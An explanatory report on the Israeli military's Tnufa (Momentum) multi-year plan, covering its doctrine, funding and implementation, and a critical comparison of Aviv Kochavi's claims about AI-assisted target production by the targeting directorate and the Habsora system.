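# The Israeli Military's Tnufa (Momentum) Plan and Aviv Kochavi's Claims About AI Target Production

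## What did the Tnufa plan set out to do?

Tnufa, Hebrew for "momentum", was the multi-year plan of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) for 2020 to 2024. Such plans cover about five years and set out what the IDF will buy, which units it will form or close, and what sort of war it will train for. Lieutenant General Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff from January 2019 to January 2023, drew up Tnufa in his first year. Its theory of how to win comes from a companion document, the Operational Concept for Victory.

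Kochavi joined the paratroopers in 1982 and commanded the Paratroopers Brigade during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s. He later led the Gaza Division, ran Military Intelligence from 2010 to 2014, took over the Northern Command on the Lebanese border, and became deputy chief of staff in 2017. As deputy, he wrote up an inquiry into how the IDF builds its forces. *מעצבים עשור* ("Designing a Decade") (Basyuk, Pecht and colleagues, 2020), the IDF planners' account of how Tnufa came about, describes the inquiry's findings as two paradoxes. The IDF kept pulling ahead in technology, yet its large operations ended without clear results, and much weaker enemies efficiently cancelled out its main strengths.

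Kochavi launched the plan on 13 February 2020, before Israel had an elected government that could approve it. According to Globes' *Chief of Staff launches plan for "more lethal" IDF*, the previous plan, Gideon, was due to run until the end of 2020, but Kochavi chose to end it a year early. Israel National News reported only that Gideon had expired at the end of 2019. *The IDF's new plan* (Gross 2020, Times of Israel) reported that Kochavi told senior officers a gap would open within a few years without faster change.

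Normally each service sends its requests to the General Staff, which approves what the budget allows. Basyuk and colleagues thought this underfunded anything that belonged to no single service, such as shared networks, so Tnufa's planning started from the concept instead. Kochavi held a "victory workshop" with the senior command in March 2019, and about 40 mixed teams then worked on the parts. In August, four groups of generals, with a fifth group as critics, played a planning game with hexagonal tiles, each representing one capability and its cost. The groups broadly agreed on about 60% of the new capabilities and about 90% of the main platforms and infrastructure. They disagreed over how far to favour innovation over readiness, defence over intelligence-gathering and attack, and nearby enemies over Iran.

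### The diagnosis

Most of what outsiders know about the thinking behind the plan comes from the Dado Center's *Military Superiority and the Momentum Multi-Year Plan* (2020), a special issue of the journal of the IDF's institute for operational concepts. Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who headed the center from 2019, explains in his foreword, *פתח דבר* (2020), that the public may examine the plan's concepts but not its details. He also says that most of the contributors helped to write the concept, which gives them a stake in how it is presented.

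In his preface to the issue, *הקדמת הרמטכ"ל* (2020), Kochavi argues that the IDF is immensely strong, but that defeating an enemy outright takes so long and costs so much that Israeli governments had for decades set only limited war aims. In his view, each round of fighting brought a few years of calm but in the longer run encouraged Iran, Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza, because their method worked. They spread launchers and fighters through dense towns, where Israeli intelligence and precision weapons have trouble finding them, and fire rockets from there at Israeli civilians for as long as the fighting lasts. Kochavi feared that Israel would gradually become unable to win, and that even striking its enemies would become too painful to consider.

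Ortal gives the history behind this in *Going on the Attack*, which the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune published in English in 2022, though its title already appears in the 2020 issue. After watching Western air power in the 1980s and 1990s, Israel's enemies turned to concealment, light infantry, proxy forces and long-range fire. The IDF called these enemies "asymmetric" and assumed they were weak, so it saw its own restraint as the main obstacle to beating them. The Operational Concept for Victory drops that view and describes Hezbollah and Hamas as "diffuse, rocket-based terror armies" that are trained, equipped and organised around a coherent idea of how to fight.

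Ortal therefore concludes that deterrence operations are a dead end. In his view, a short campaign meant to hurt the enemy and restore quiet works like a vaccine, exposing the enemy to a small dose of Israeli power and teaching him to survive a larger one. This was a change of doctrine. Samaan, in *'Decisive Victory' and Israel's Quest for a New Military Strategy* (2023), points out that the IDF's 2015 doctrine had accepted that such operations, which officers called "mowing the grass", could only weaken an enemy. Ortal still leaves limited operations open to governments, but he denies that they are the proper test of the army.

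That test needed a new definition of victory. Yaakov Lappin explains in *The IDF's Momentum Plan* (BESA Center, 2020) that ground forces used to succeed by reaching the tips of the "blue arrows" on their maps. Against an enemy who can keep firing from tunnels and apartment blocks, reaching the line often doesn't decide the battle. Under Tnufa, victory means destroying as many enemy capabilities as possible (launchers, command posts, weapons stores, commanders, fighters) in the shortest time and with the fewest casualties. Time matters because every day under rocket fire shuts down part of the economy. In Seth Frantzman's report on the launch, *Israel Rolls Out New Wartime Plan to Reform Armed Forces* (Middle East Forum), IDF spokesman Jonathan Conricus described a triangle of time, achievement and cost. Kochavi lists the same three in his preface but gives no figure for any of them. That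 leaves the definition somewhat vague, since an army can always destroy more, or do it faster, without reaching a point where it has clearly won.

### Ortal's three principles

*Multi-domain combat* means combining land, air, sea, cyber, electronic warfare and intelligence under one command for one mission. Armies have long combined their arms, but Ortal wants to extend this down to the battalion and the company. JNS's *In preparing for future battlefield, IDF focuses on speed and lethality* describes a company commander with his own drones overhead, a link to helicopters and to tanks over the horizon, and the means to fight on the electromagnetic spectrum. An enemy finds it harder to adapt when a small unit can threaten it in more ways at once.

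The *smart suit* is Ortal's proposal for transforming an army without spending impossible sums or leaving it unready for war in the meantime. He compares it to a "smart city", which keeps its roads and traffic lights and adds a layer of sensors and data processing to make better use of them. The IDF would likewise keep its existing tanks, aircraft and brigades. It would add a layer of drone squadrons belonging to tactical units, other sensors, joint databases and software that extracts useful information from the data. Ortal admits that this layer is not cheap, but it costs far less than a new army.

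The aim changes from seizing land to *negating enemy capabilities*. In the wars from 1948 to 1973, Israeli forces could make an Arab army collapse by threatening to encircle it. A force organised around rockets can lose territory and keep fighting, because its purpose is continuous fire into Israel. The IDF therefore has to take away its ability to fire. Ortal thinks intelligence and long-range strikes cannot do this alone. Troops must also enter enemy territory, because contact with them forces hidden fighters to move, communicate and shoot, which gives off signals that sensors can detect.

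Firing itself gives the enemy away most clearly. Take a rocket crew that keeps its launcher in a garage in southern Lebanon:

1. The crew fires. Until then it may have given off nothing that a sensor could detect.
2. Radars and drones with the nearest Israeli unit register the launch and work out where it came from.
3. The system checks the location against other information, and the IDF decides whether its rules permit an attack.
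4. The network passes the location to every unit that might act on it. Gross describes a program, nicknamed the "Waze of War" after the navigation app, that shows commanders the targets on a map together with the available means of striking them, from artillery to jets.
5. The nearest suitable unit strikes before the crew can hide again.

In *מוכנות צה"ל לטרנספורמציה הדיגיטלית* ("The IDF's Readiness for Digital Transformation"), an article in the IDF journal Maarachot, Levi quotes a version of this chain in which locating, verifying, deciding and striking take seconds. The IDF uses the term "exposure" for locating a hidden enemy precisely enough to hit him.

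Losing one launcher matters little to Hezbollah, whose arsenal Samaan puts at an estimated 130,000 rockets. To stop fire on that scale, the IDF would have to repeat the chain many times a day, and extra aircraft and bombs are of little use once it runs out of known targets. Ynetnews' *IDF five-year plan* reported an ambition to attack thousands of targets in a single day. D., A. and R. (2020), who come from the world of military intelligence, argued in *מבוא ל"עליונות מודיעינית"* ("Introduction to 'Intelligence Superiority'") that intelligence should produce targets at a rate that matches the IDF's firepower, and precisely enough for strikes in crowded areas. A target bank, the list that the IDF prepares before a war, covers some of this need, but the IDF has to find a crew again after it moves.

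This is also the part of the theory most open to criticism. Samaan argues that a swift victory requires comprehensive intelligence on the enemy, and he doubted that Israel had it for Hezbollah's launchers or the tunnels under Gaza. He adds that the concept assumes Israel can decide when a war starts and ends.

### What the IDF announced in 2020

Gross reports that the plan included buying missiles, drones, armoured vehicles, air-defence batteries, helicopters and ships, including four Sa'ar-6 missile ships to guard Israel's gas platforms and a replacement for transport helicopters that were 51 years old. The air-defence batteries would form one nationwide system, mostly in fixed positions. Globes adds sensors, communications equipment and more data storage, because the IDF could not store all of its field intelligence units' data for long.

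The plan called for new units and offices as well as equipment. The IDF announced a new infantry division, the 99th, and planned to retrain the Kfir Brigade, until then a counter-terrorism force working mostly in the West Bank, to fight on every front. It also planned an experimental brigade that would combine ground troops with aircraft, and a General Staff post devoted to Iran. Kochavi's preface lists a multi-dimensional unit, a targeting directorate, a brigade for developing new combat methods and an administration for digital transformation.

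Reports of the closures differ. Gross writes that an entire armoured brigade was to close and two ageing air squadrons were to give way to newer aircraft, and BICOM, a British research centre on Israel, reports much the same. The Middle East Forum report and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF appoints general to lead new Iran Command as threat escalates* list one tank battalion and one squadron. The Jerusalem Post was describing only the coming year, which may explain part of the difference.

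Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, supported much of the plan but complained that it put too little weight on attack. His office said he had asked for the military's offensive capabilities to "be further advanced", according to Ynetnews. The criticism was odd, since Kochavi had just summed up the plan as greater lethality, and neither Ynetnews nor Globes recorded which capabilities Netanyahu had in mind. An election was less than three weeks away, and BICOM thought the remark was probably electioneering. The IDF told Globes that Tnufa overlapped a great deal with Netanyahu's National Security Concept 2030.

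Other critics doubted the concept itself. Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel and well-known military analyst, told Samaan in an interview that the reform was a "PR stunt, no more" because changes of this size take years or decades. According to BICOM, Amos Harel of Haaretz complained that the plan ignored the reserves, who had played a crucial part in every past campaign. Shmuel Shmuel, a researcher at the Dado Center, also dissented. His essay in Ortal's special issue argues that clear military superiority was a brief historical exception and that Western armies waste their resources trying to restore it. Ortal concedes in *להדליק את האור, לכבות את האש* ("Turn On the Light, Extinguish the Fire") that the concept met with a fair amount of cynicism. He also thought it should give a more central place to his own idea of using ground manoeuvre to expose launchers, so his account of the theory is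 partly advocacy.

### How much the 2020 texts say about AI

They say rather little about it by name, with one clear exception.

| Text | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| Kochavi's preface | No mention by name; the stress falls on sensors, data networks and linking every unit to every other |
| Ortal's *Going on the Attack* | No mention by name; "automation", information processing and joint databases |
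| Basyuk and colleagues | One mention, beside digital networks and robotics, under the fifth of six goals |
| Levi | Several mentions, mostly in lists with cloud computing, automation and the like |
| D. and colleagues | Frequent mentions; AI is central to their programme for intelligence |
| BESA Center | One mention, with new sensors and machine learning |
| Middle East Forum | One mention, as a way of binding units together |

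The launch reports by Gross, Globes and Ynetnews do not mention AI at all.

The exception matters because D. and his colleagues were writing about the part of the IDF that finds targets. They argue that the sensors collect more than human analysts can process, and that the separate pieces of information do not form a picture of the enemy on their own. They propose combining heavy computing power, a data architecture that ties every kind of information to a precise digital map, and AI that multiplies what an intelligence officer can do.

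A word count is weak evidence about a classified plan. D. and his colleagues say they kept parts of their article deliberately vague, and Kochavi's list of things the IDF needed includes "advanced information extraction", which could easily cover machine learning. Still, in public the IDF emphasized connection, speed and firepower, with AI as one tool among several. Samaan, writing in 2023, gives AI more prominence. He expects it to play a major role in coordinating units, and reports that Kochavi's team credited it with widening the IDF's coverage of potential targets. Readers of later accounts like this one could easily take Tnufa for more of an AI plan than the IDF presented in 2020.

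## How was the plan funded, and how much of it was carried out?

Tnufa never received the multi-year budget or formal cabinet approval that such a plan is supposed to have. Kochavi went ahead anyway, mostly by moving money within the defence budget and closing units. The air force and intelligence gained most from this, and the ground forces least.

### The money

The IDF never published the plan's cost. In February 2020 it told Globes that 40 billion new Israeli shekels (NIS) over a decade, or NIS 4 billion a year, was a reasonable figure, but that number came from Netanyahu's National Security Concept 2030, not from a costing of Tnufa. *The "Tnufa" Multi-Year Plan for the IDF* (2020), by Shmuel Even of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, cites media reports of a similar request. The IDF therefore wanted an extra sum each year equal to roughly 5.5% of the 2019 gross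 defence budget, which was about NIS 73 billion including American aid.

In January 2020, Netanyahu, Kochavi and the finance and defence ministers agreed on NIS 2 billion to start the plan. Sources differ on the period this covered. Globes' *NIS 2b added to defense budget for home defense missiles* (2020) gives NIS 800 million to 1 billion in each of two years, and Heller (2020), in *Bennett Approves IDF's "Momentum" Plan*, also says two years. Israel Hayom's *IDF's 'momentum' gets much needed monetary push* does not give a period. Six months later, Ynetnews' *Despite economic crisis, Netanyahu seeks NIS 3.3 billion more for defense* described NIS 2 billion as an addition to the annual budget. Two years is the better reading, because both reports that give it were published within about a week of the deal. Ynetnews was describing what the IDF had asked for in late 2019, which may have been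 more than it got.

In mid-February, Gross reported that the military still didn't have even this sum. Israel was running on a continuation budget, which gives each ministry a twelfth of its last approved budget every month. The Finance Ministry told Globes that any addition for defence would have to come out of other ministries' budgets, and that the security cabinet, the group of ministers responsible for defence, had to approve the transfer.

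Defence Minister Naftali Bennett approved the plan on 26 January. Heller expected the security cabinet to approve it at its next meeting, but according to Even, the government postponed the discussion until after the March election. By then Israel was dealing with the pandemic, and in July the Bank of Israel forecast that the economy would shrink by 6% that year.

On 22 July 2020 Netanyahu ordered officials to find another NIS 3.3 billion for defence. His office said the money was for regular operations, the barrier along the Gaza Strip and other urgent needs, and did not mention Tnufa. Israel National News reported that the government raised the defence budget by more than NIS 3 billion in September. In INSS's *The Defense Budget for 2021* (2021), Even and Sasson Hadad, a former financial adviser to the chief of staff, conclude that the additions for 2020 and early 2021 probably just kept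 the budget at its 2019 value. If so, the IDF began Tnufa with about as much money as it had before.

Near the end of 2021, a parliamentary committee added NIS 7.4 billion and then NIS 1.5 billion to that year's defence budget, according to JNS's *Knesset approves billions in extra defense spending for 'classified objectives'*. Because the purposes were secret, outsiders can't tell how much of this went to Tnufa.

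In July 2021 Bennett's new government agreed on a defence budget of NIS 58 billion for 2022. This net figure excludes American aid, so it is not comparable with the gross NIS 73 billion. The net budget for 2019 was NIS 55.3 billion according to Even and Hadad, or NIS 55.5 billion according to Lappin and Forrester in *Israeli defence budget moves forward with government agreement*. By either figure, the budget rose by less than 5% over three years.

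Benny Gantz, then defence minister, said the new budget would allow the IDF to carry out Tnufa. In JNS's *New IDF defense budget doesn't mark end of struggle over military funds*, however, Hadad said the budget was NIS 2–3 billion less than the ministry had requested and left funding for 2023 and 2024 undecided. He expected every programme to continue, but some on a smaller scale. The request also had to cover the May 2021 operation in Gaza, rehabilitation for wounded veterans and university fees for former combat soldiers, so Tnufa would not have received all the extra money even if the request had been met in full.

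### Why the approval never came

The plan reached the security cabinet in mid-2019, between two elections. Israel voted again in March 2020 and March 2021, and Israeli law does not let a caretaker government pass a budget for its successor. The finance minister in the coalition formed in 2020 wanted to pass the 2020 and 2021 budgets separately, contrary to the coalition agreement, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, dissolved in December 2020 without passing either.

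The Finance Ministry and the IDF also disagreed about what the IDF should give up in return. The ministry wanted men to serve 24 to 28 months instead of the existing 32, and to cut pension supplements that cost an estimated NIS 800 million. The IDF had second thoughts about a cut to 30 months that the law already required.

The elections explain the plan's lack of a budget better than its lack of ministerial approval. In August 2020, Even argued that ministers could approve the plan in general terms and leave a multi-year budget for later. Ministers discussed Tnufa that November, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's government audit, *Meeting the Gideon Multi-Year Plan Objectives* (2022). But The Jerusalem Post reported that they had not approved it by the time the audit ended in June 2021. The cabinet had approved $9 billion of American equipment that February without a state budget,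 so a lack of time or legal power can't fully explain why ministers had not approved Tnufa.

In a later audit, the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) blamed the absence of an approved national security concept. Ynetnews' *Israel lacked binding national security doctrine before October 7* reports the comptroller's finding that Kochavi replaced the Gideon plan early without formal political approval. National Security Concept 2030, the source of the NIS 4 billion figure, had never gone to the cabinet for formal approval. Netanyahu's office replied that ministers had seen the draft, that security agencies had received instructions based on it, and that no law required the cabinet to approve it.

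Gideon had much firmer financial and political backing than Tnufa. The defence and finance ministers signed a multi-year budget agreement in November 2015, and the security cabinet unanimously approved the plan on 20 April 2016 (Prime Minister's Media Adviser, *Security Cabinet communique*, 2016). The original gross defence budgets for Gideon's five years totalled NIS 349 billion. According to Even, only two IDF plans in the previous two decades, Gideon and Tefen (2008–2012), ran for at least four of their five years. Both had multi-year budgets and followed state commissions that recommended more defence spending.

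Approval did not guarantee close supervision, though. The comptroller found that defence ministers gave the cabinet only one of the annual progress reports it had required on Gideon, and that the IDF missed some of its targets for spare parts and ammunition. Gideon mainly gave the IDF predictability. The defence and finance ministries did not reach another multi-year agreement until June 2023, five months after Kochavi left.

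### How the IDF went ahead

Kochavi announced in December 2019 that Tnufa was already in effect. In January 2021 he said the IDF had moved NIS 3 billion within the year's defence budget to implement it, equal to three quarters of the reported annual request. That was more than the roughly NIS 2.4 billion a year that the Defence Ministry estimated it could redirect at short notice under Gideon, when existing obligations took about 97% of its budget.

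The IDF freed some of the money by closing units, including tank units. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of Building Up of the Force of the Armored Corps* (2023), in 2020 the IDF began to carry out its new plan for the number of tank units before the defence minister had presented it to the security cabinet. This broke the law on reserve service and went against the prime minister's summary of discussions that January. Ministers saw the change in November, but nobody asked them to approve it.

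Tamir Hayman and Eden Kaduri write in INSS's *The Changing of the Guard* (May 2023) that Kochavi followed a policy of "cannons before socks" and moved money from soldiers' welfare to operations during the pandemic. Combat troops complained of poor conditions and medical care.

American aid, worth $3.8 billion a year, was more dependable, and Even says it paid for most of the IDF's new arms and force buildup. Lappin reported in *Israeli cabinet approves USD9 bn in new acquisitions* that the February 2021 package included a fighter squadron and refuelling aircraft. The package cost more than the aid then available, so the cabinet also had to approve a way of financing the difference. Israel can spend most of the aid only in the United States, and the part it may convert into shekels was shrinking, which probably favoured aircraft over Israeli-made equipment.

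Uncertainty about the shekel budget also made it harder to sign long contracts with Israeli suppliers, according to Even and Hadad. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Planning and Control of the Ministry of Defense's Budget Authorization to Commit* (2024) reports that from 2020 to 2022 the ministry made on average 36% of its shekel payments to the three biggest defence firms in the last quarter of the year, after it learned how much money it had. But the ministry also planned badly. From 2017 to 2022 it used on average only 73% of the sum it was allowed to commit to multi-year contracts, so a larger allowance would not necessarily have bought more.

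The IDF built a good deal under Tnufa, though not evenly. A 2021 column in Israel Hayom, *Quick agreement on the defense budget prevented harm to the IDF*, claimed that the lack of funding had made the plan stall, which seems too strong.

### What the IDF built

Hayman and Kaduri give the fullest public assessment. They confirm that political leaders never formally approved or funded Tnufa as a multi-year plan, but they call the changes under Kochavi revolutionary. Hayman sat on the General Staff from 2015 to 2022 and led Military Intelligence from 2018 to 2021, so he is well informed but partly judging his own work, and the assessment of intelligence is favorable.

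They say that the IDF greatly strengthened three capabilities:

- **Tactical intelligence:** reliable information in real time, good enough to find a target and strike it.
- **Air strikes:** a larger stock of bombs and the ability to hit many targets accurately in a short time.
- **Digital networks:** new systems for collecting and processing information, and an "operational internet" that connects intelligence with the air force.

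The Digital Transformation Administration was responsible for the operational internet. *As IDF goes high-tech, new 'digital transformation' commander takes role* (Gross, 2019) attributes the administration to Kochavi's plan but also dates it to 2018, before he became chief of staff, so the credit given to Tnufa is somewhat overstated. The administration also worked on phasing out the IDF's fax machines. Major General Lior Carmeli, head of the Teleprocessing Corps, publicly linked AI to this work before Tnufa's launch. At the ceremony for the administration's new commander in November 2019, he said AI helped the IDF process large amounts of information and make "effective and lethal decisions".

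In January 2023, JNS's *Former IDF chief of staff left his successor a network-based war machine* (2023) described a battalion digitally linked to surrounding forces and to Military Intelligence, so that its company commanders could fight in the multi-domain way Ortal had proposed. The IDF showed such methods to 24 foreign delegations at a live-fire exercise in September 2022. A prepared exercise is weak evidence of how a network will perform in war. The same article describes a fully networked army as something the IDF might achieve by 2030.

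*A Specific Plan for Building Up of Force* (2023), an outside review by the State Comptroller of Israel, suggests that the IDF only partly carried out a smaller programme that Kochavi started in January 2019 and Tnufa later expanded. The programme had a budget of hundreds of millions of shekels. The IDF carried out most of the communications work as planned, and all but two of the weapons in one purchasing plan arrived on time. But one weapon under development was about a year and a half late, and some components had still not arrived three years after the launch. The published version withholds the weapons' names, so readers can't tell how much these delays mattered.

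Kochavi also split the Planning Directorate, which had handled force buildup, strategy and foreign military relations. One successor took over IDF-wide force buildup. The other, the Strategy and Third Circle Directorate, opened in June 2020 and took over strategy, foreign relations and Iran ("third circle" is the IDF's term for distant enemies). Kochavi wanted one general whose daily job was Iran. Assaf Orion and Udi Dekel, both former heads of the IDF's Strategic Division, pointed out in INSS's *The Planning Directorate in "Momentum"* (2020) that this general would plan and coordinate but not command any operations. They also worried that he would lose the influence that came with control over resources, and that Iran would take attention away from everything else. In April 2021 the directorate's first head, Tal Kelman, said readiness against Iran had improved significantly, though he was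 assessing his own area of responsibility.

### Ground forces and the turn towards Iran

The multidimensional unit was meant to show the ground forces the new way of fighting. It put infantry, armour, combat engineers, intelligence, communications specialists and air force personnel under one lieutenant colonel, the rank that usually commands a battalion. *IDF forms first 'multi-dimensional' unit* (Lappin, 2020) reported that the IDF expected the unit to reach a high level of readiness that year. In May 2023, Hayman and Kaduri wrote that it was still the only one of its kind and not yet fully operational, and that the IDF was struggling to copy it across the ground forces.

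They call ground forces and logistics the "Achilles' heel" of the buildup. The IDF spent substantial sums on ground manoeuvre, and field commanders received better intelligence, but the ground forces still lacked the capabilities to fulfil their mission. In 2020 Gross had reported that the plan put infantry and tanks at the forefront. The shortfall is also a serious problem for Ortal's theory, which depends on ground troops to expose the enemy.

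Iran was a major reason for the change of priorities. In May 2019, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran began to breach its limits on uranium enrichment. The General Staff had to prepare for a possible strike on Iran without an assured budget increase. According to Hayman and Kaduri, it chose investments that would be useful "in both Iran and Gaza". Bombs, aircraft, intelligence and communications links were useful in both places, while most ground equipment was not. The air force and Military Intelligence therefore received more, and the ground forces changed less than any other part of the IDF.

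Ynetnews' *Israel okays NIS 58B defense budget, including billions for potential Iran strike* reports that the 2022 budget included NIS 7 billion for a possible attack on Iran. That is more than twice the entire rise in the net budget since 2019. Unless earlier budgets had set aside similar sums, this must have left less money for other programmes.

Hayman and Kaduri urged Kochavi's successor, Herzi Halevi, to replace the division as the army's basic formation with small, well-protected units modelled on the multidimensional unit. They believed the IDF already had the necessary technology and equipment and mostly needed to organise them. That looks optimistic, because the IDF had spent more than three years on the first unit without finishing it.

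## What is the targeting directorate, and what did Kochavi claim for its AI?

The targeting directorate coordinates the IDF's search for targets. It is part of Military Intelligence but works for every regional command and service. Kochavi ordered its creation when he took office in January 2019. On 14 March, IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reported that Tamir Hayman, then head of Military Intelligence, had opened its Targeting Center that week at the Glilot base near Tel Aviv. The staff were to use data science and machine learning to find targets, starting with Gaza.

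The center had already been working for about a month, so it must have started within weeks of Kochavi's order, which is very fast for a new military body. In remarks at the opening, published by Israel National News, Hayman said Military Intelligence had decided to put its best people and technology into targeting even before Kochavi made it a priority, which helps explain the speed. The technical work began even earlier. The Jerusalem Post traces the IDF's use of data mining to about 2010, when Kochavi ran Military Intelligence. The Washington Post reports that by February 2021 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had experimented with data science for more than seven years.

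The directorate is almost a year older than Tnufa, although Kochavi's preface to the plan listed it among the new units. He also blurred the order of events in June 2023, when he said that the IDF had established the directorate "three years ago", which would mean 2020. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, from November 2023, says four years, which fits the reports from when the directorate opened. The press had linked the two by July 2021, when Ahronheim's *The AI game changer* described using AI to enlarge the target bank as a central part of the Momentum plan.

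### Why the IDF wanted it

Between earlier Gaza campaigns, the IDF built up its target bank, then used it up quickly once fighting began. According to The Jerusalem Post, the supply dropped after the first days, partly because the IDF had hit most of the best targets and partly because Hamas had moved its people and weapons. Finding a commander's new hiding place took much more intelligence work than finding a crew that had just fired a rocket. Noah Sylvia writes in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the air force would run out of known targets after a few weeks. Tnufa's intended pace of strikes would have made the shortage worse.

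More sensors alone could not solve this. In *הדרך אל הכישלון המודיעיני* ("The Road to the Intelligence Failure"), a chapter of an IDF-published book on the attack of 7 October 2023, Asaf Heller identifies human analysts as the bottleneck, as D. and his colleagues did in 2020. Heller, a reserve colonel, worked in intelligence research and operations research for the air force and Military Intelligence.

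Some of the delay came from how targeting staff shared information. Before 2019 the IDF's targeting staff worked at many different sites, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they sometimes argued over whether to share information. To pass a target to the air force, someone might call on a special red phone, and the person at the other end would write the details down by hand and then type them into another system. The directorate put 200 targeting soldiers in one place and moved most of this communication onto computers. The soldiers took a three-month targeting course, and their average age was 24 or 25, which is old for a conscript army.

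### How a target is produced

The IDF's official account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF 2024), which it last updated in October 2026, sets out the rules. The Washington Post's interviews with people who knew the systems fill in some of the practice. Put together, they give roughly this sequence for a building or a buried launcher:

1. **Collection.** Satellites, drones, intercepted calls and messages, informants, captured documents and ground sensors supply the raw information.
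2. **Data fusion.** Software combines the information in a shared store, which soldiers call "the pool", and links items that concern the same place or person.
3. **Recommendation.** A program such as Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests objects that may have a connection to an armed group.
4. **Analyst review.** An intelligence analyst examines the basis for the suggestion, looks at other sources where they are relevant, and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. Before October 2023, analysts needed at least two independent sources.
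5. **Approval.** An authorised intelligence officer approves the target. According to The Washington Post, a military lawyer also had to validate it before it entered the bank.
6. **Strike.** An operational commander, not the analyst, decides whether to attack, after weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. For targets already in the bank, staff first check that the military object is still there and that no civilians have moved in.

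Soldiers have since disputed how closely the IDF kept to these rules in the war that began in October 2023.

Unit 8200 developed Habsora, which won an innovation award in 2020, and the IDF first used it in an operation in May 2021. The Washington Post describes it as a collection of hundreds of predictive algorithms that analysts can query. Engineers trained one image-recognition algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide where it had buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst would still have to confirm that any fabric the algorithm found was hiding a rocket.

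Accounts differ on how much of the work Habsora does. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had advised the IDF on targeting, told Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, that other programs sort the data and Habsora then makes the recommendation, imitating what a group of intelligence officers used to do. Sylvia doubts that any army would trust software with so much, and thinks it more likely that the software picks out patterns and areas of interest while people build the actual target. The IDF's account is close to his: it says Habsora points analysts towards certain objects and cannot select or generate targets on its own. But Sylvia also cites an IDF statement that the aim was a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendations and the analyst's, which suggests that Habsora recommends something more complete than an area to examine.

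A count of "AI targets" could include every spot that the software flagged, or only the targets that an analyst completed with its help.

### Kochavi's figures

Kochavi gave his more modest figure while he was still chief of staff, at a conference of Military Intelligence's Gazit Institute on Sunday, 4 December 2022. JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* reports that he said the Targets Center had connected existing sensors to advanced AI, and that the IDF now produced as many targets "in a month or two, depending on the arena" as it used to identify in a year. The headline leaves out "or two, depending on the arena". A photo caption with the article dates the conference to 4 November, but that was a Friday, and the article says he spoke on Sunday. IDF's *The "Gazit" Institute Winter Conference* (2022) gives the correct date.

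The better-known figure comes from an interview in June 2023, five months after he left office. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Kochavi described the directorate as a machine that turns vast amounts of data into targets faster and more effectively than any person could. He said the IDF had previously produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that once it activated this machine in Guardian of the Walls, the May 2021 operation, it produced 100 new ones every day and attacked half of them.

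The two statements imply very different gains. Producing a year's targets in one or two months is a 12-fold or 6-fold increase. At 100 targets a day, the directorate would produce 36,500 in a year, or 730 times the old 50. Kochavi did not say that it could sustain this rate, and the operation lasted only 11 days. In that time the directorate would have produced 1,100 targets, as many as the old system produced in 22 years.

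Others have made similar comparisons. The Jerusalem Post visited the target bank's headquarters in spring 2023, according to its article *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza*, and reported that the unit used to find and approve 10 targets in 10 days and now managed about 100. Mimran told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that he thought Habsora and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Liran Antebi, a senior researcher at Tel Aviv University, said in Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world* that in 2021 the IDF generated 200 "quality targets" in 12 days, which had once taken a year.

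| Who gave the figure | Before | After | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, December 2022 | One year's targets | The same number in 1–2 months | 6 to 12 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023 | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in May 2021 | About 730 times, if annualised |
| The Jerusalem Post, spring 2023 | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Mimran, December 2023 | 50–100 in 300 days | About 200 in 10–12 days | 50 to 120 times |
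| Antebi | 200 in a year | 200 in 12 days | About 30 times |

Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day is also higher than other officers' figures for the same operation. A senior officer quoted by Ahronheim said the new center produced "hundreds of targets" as the fighting developed. In a talk at Tel Aviv University, Colonel Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's AI center, said that intelligence staff used the unit's AI tools to create a bank of 200 new targets during the operation, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. That is about 18 a day. Mimran and Antebi also use 200, but their estimates may come from the same source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Washington Post, also citing a talk by an 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University, reports that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets.

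These numbers are consistent if Kochavi's "machine" is the whole directorate. He introduced it as a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers, "powered by AI capabilities". On that reading, the AI tools supplied 200 of the directorate's roughly 1,100 targets. Alternatively, he may have presented the figure for a very good day as typical. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, but neither reading supports the common claim that an AI system found 100 targets a day by itself.

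### Why the gains differ so much

Most of the gap between 6-fold and 730-fold comes from comparing peace with war. War exposes more of the enemy, and the IDF concentrates its sensors and staff on one front, so some rise in output would have happened without any AI. Kochavi compared the 100 targets a day with a peacetime year. A fair comparison would use the number of new targets the IDF found on an average day of an earlier war, such as the one in Gaza in 2014.

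A better comparison comes from Ahronheim's article, which says the IDF gathered thousands of targets in Gaza, mostly in peacetime, in the two years before May 2021. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is 1,000 a year, or 20 times Kochavi's old figure for the same front. This makes his December 2022 claim look reasonable, or even cautious, for Gaza.

The old rates also vary by a factor of about seven. The Jerusalem Post's figure of 10 targets in 10 days equals 365 a year, while Kochavi's is 50 a year. His figure covers only Gaza, but the newspaper's probably covers every front, including Lebanon, where the target bank had grown from hundreds to thousands. Antebi's comparison implies 200 a year for an unspecified area.

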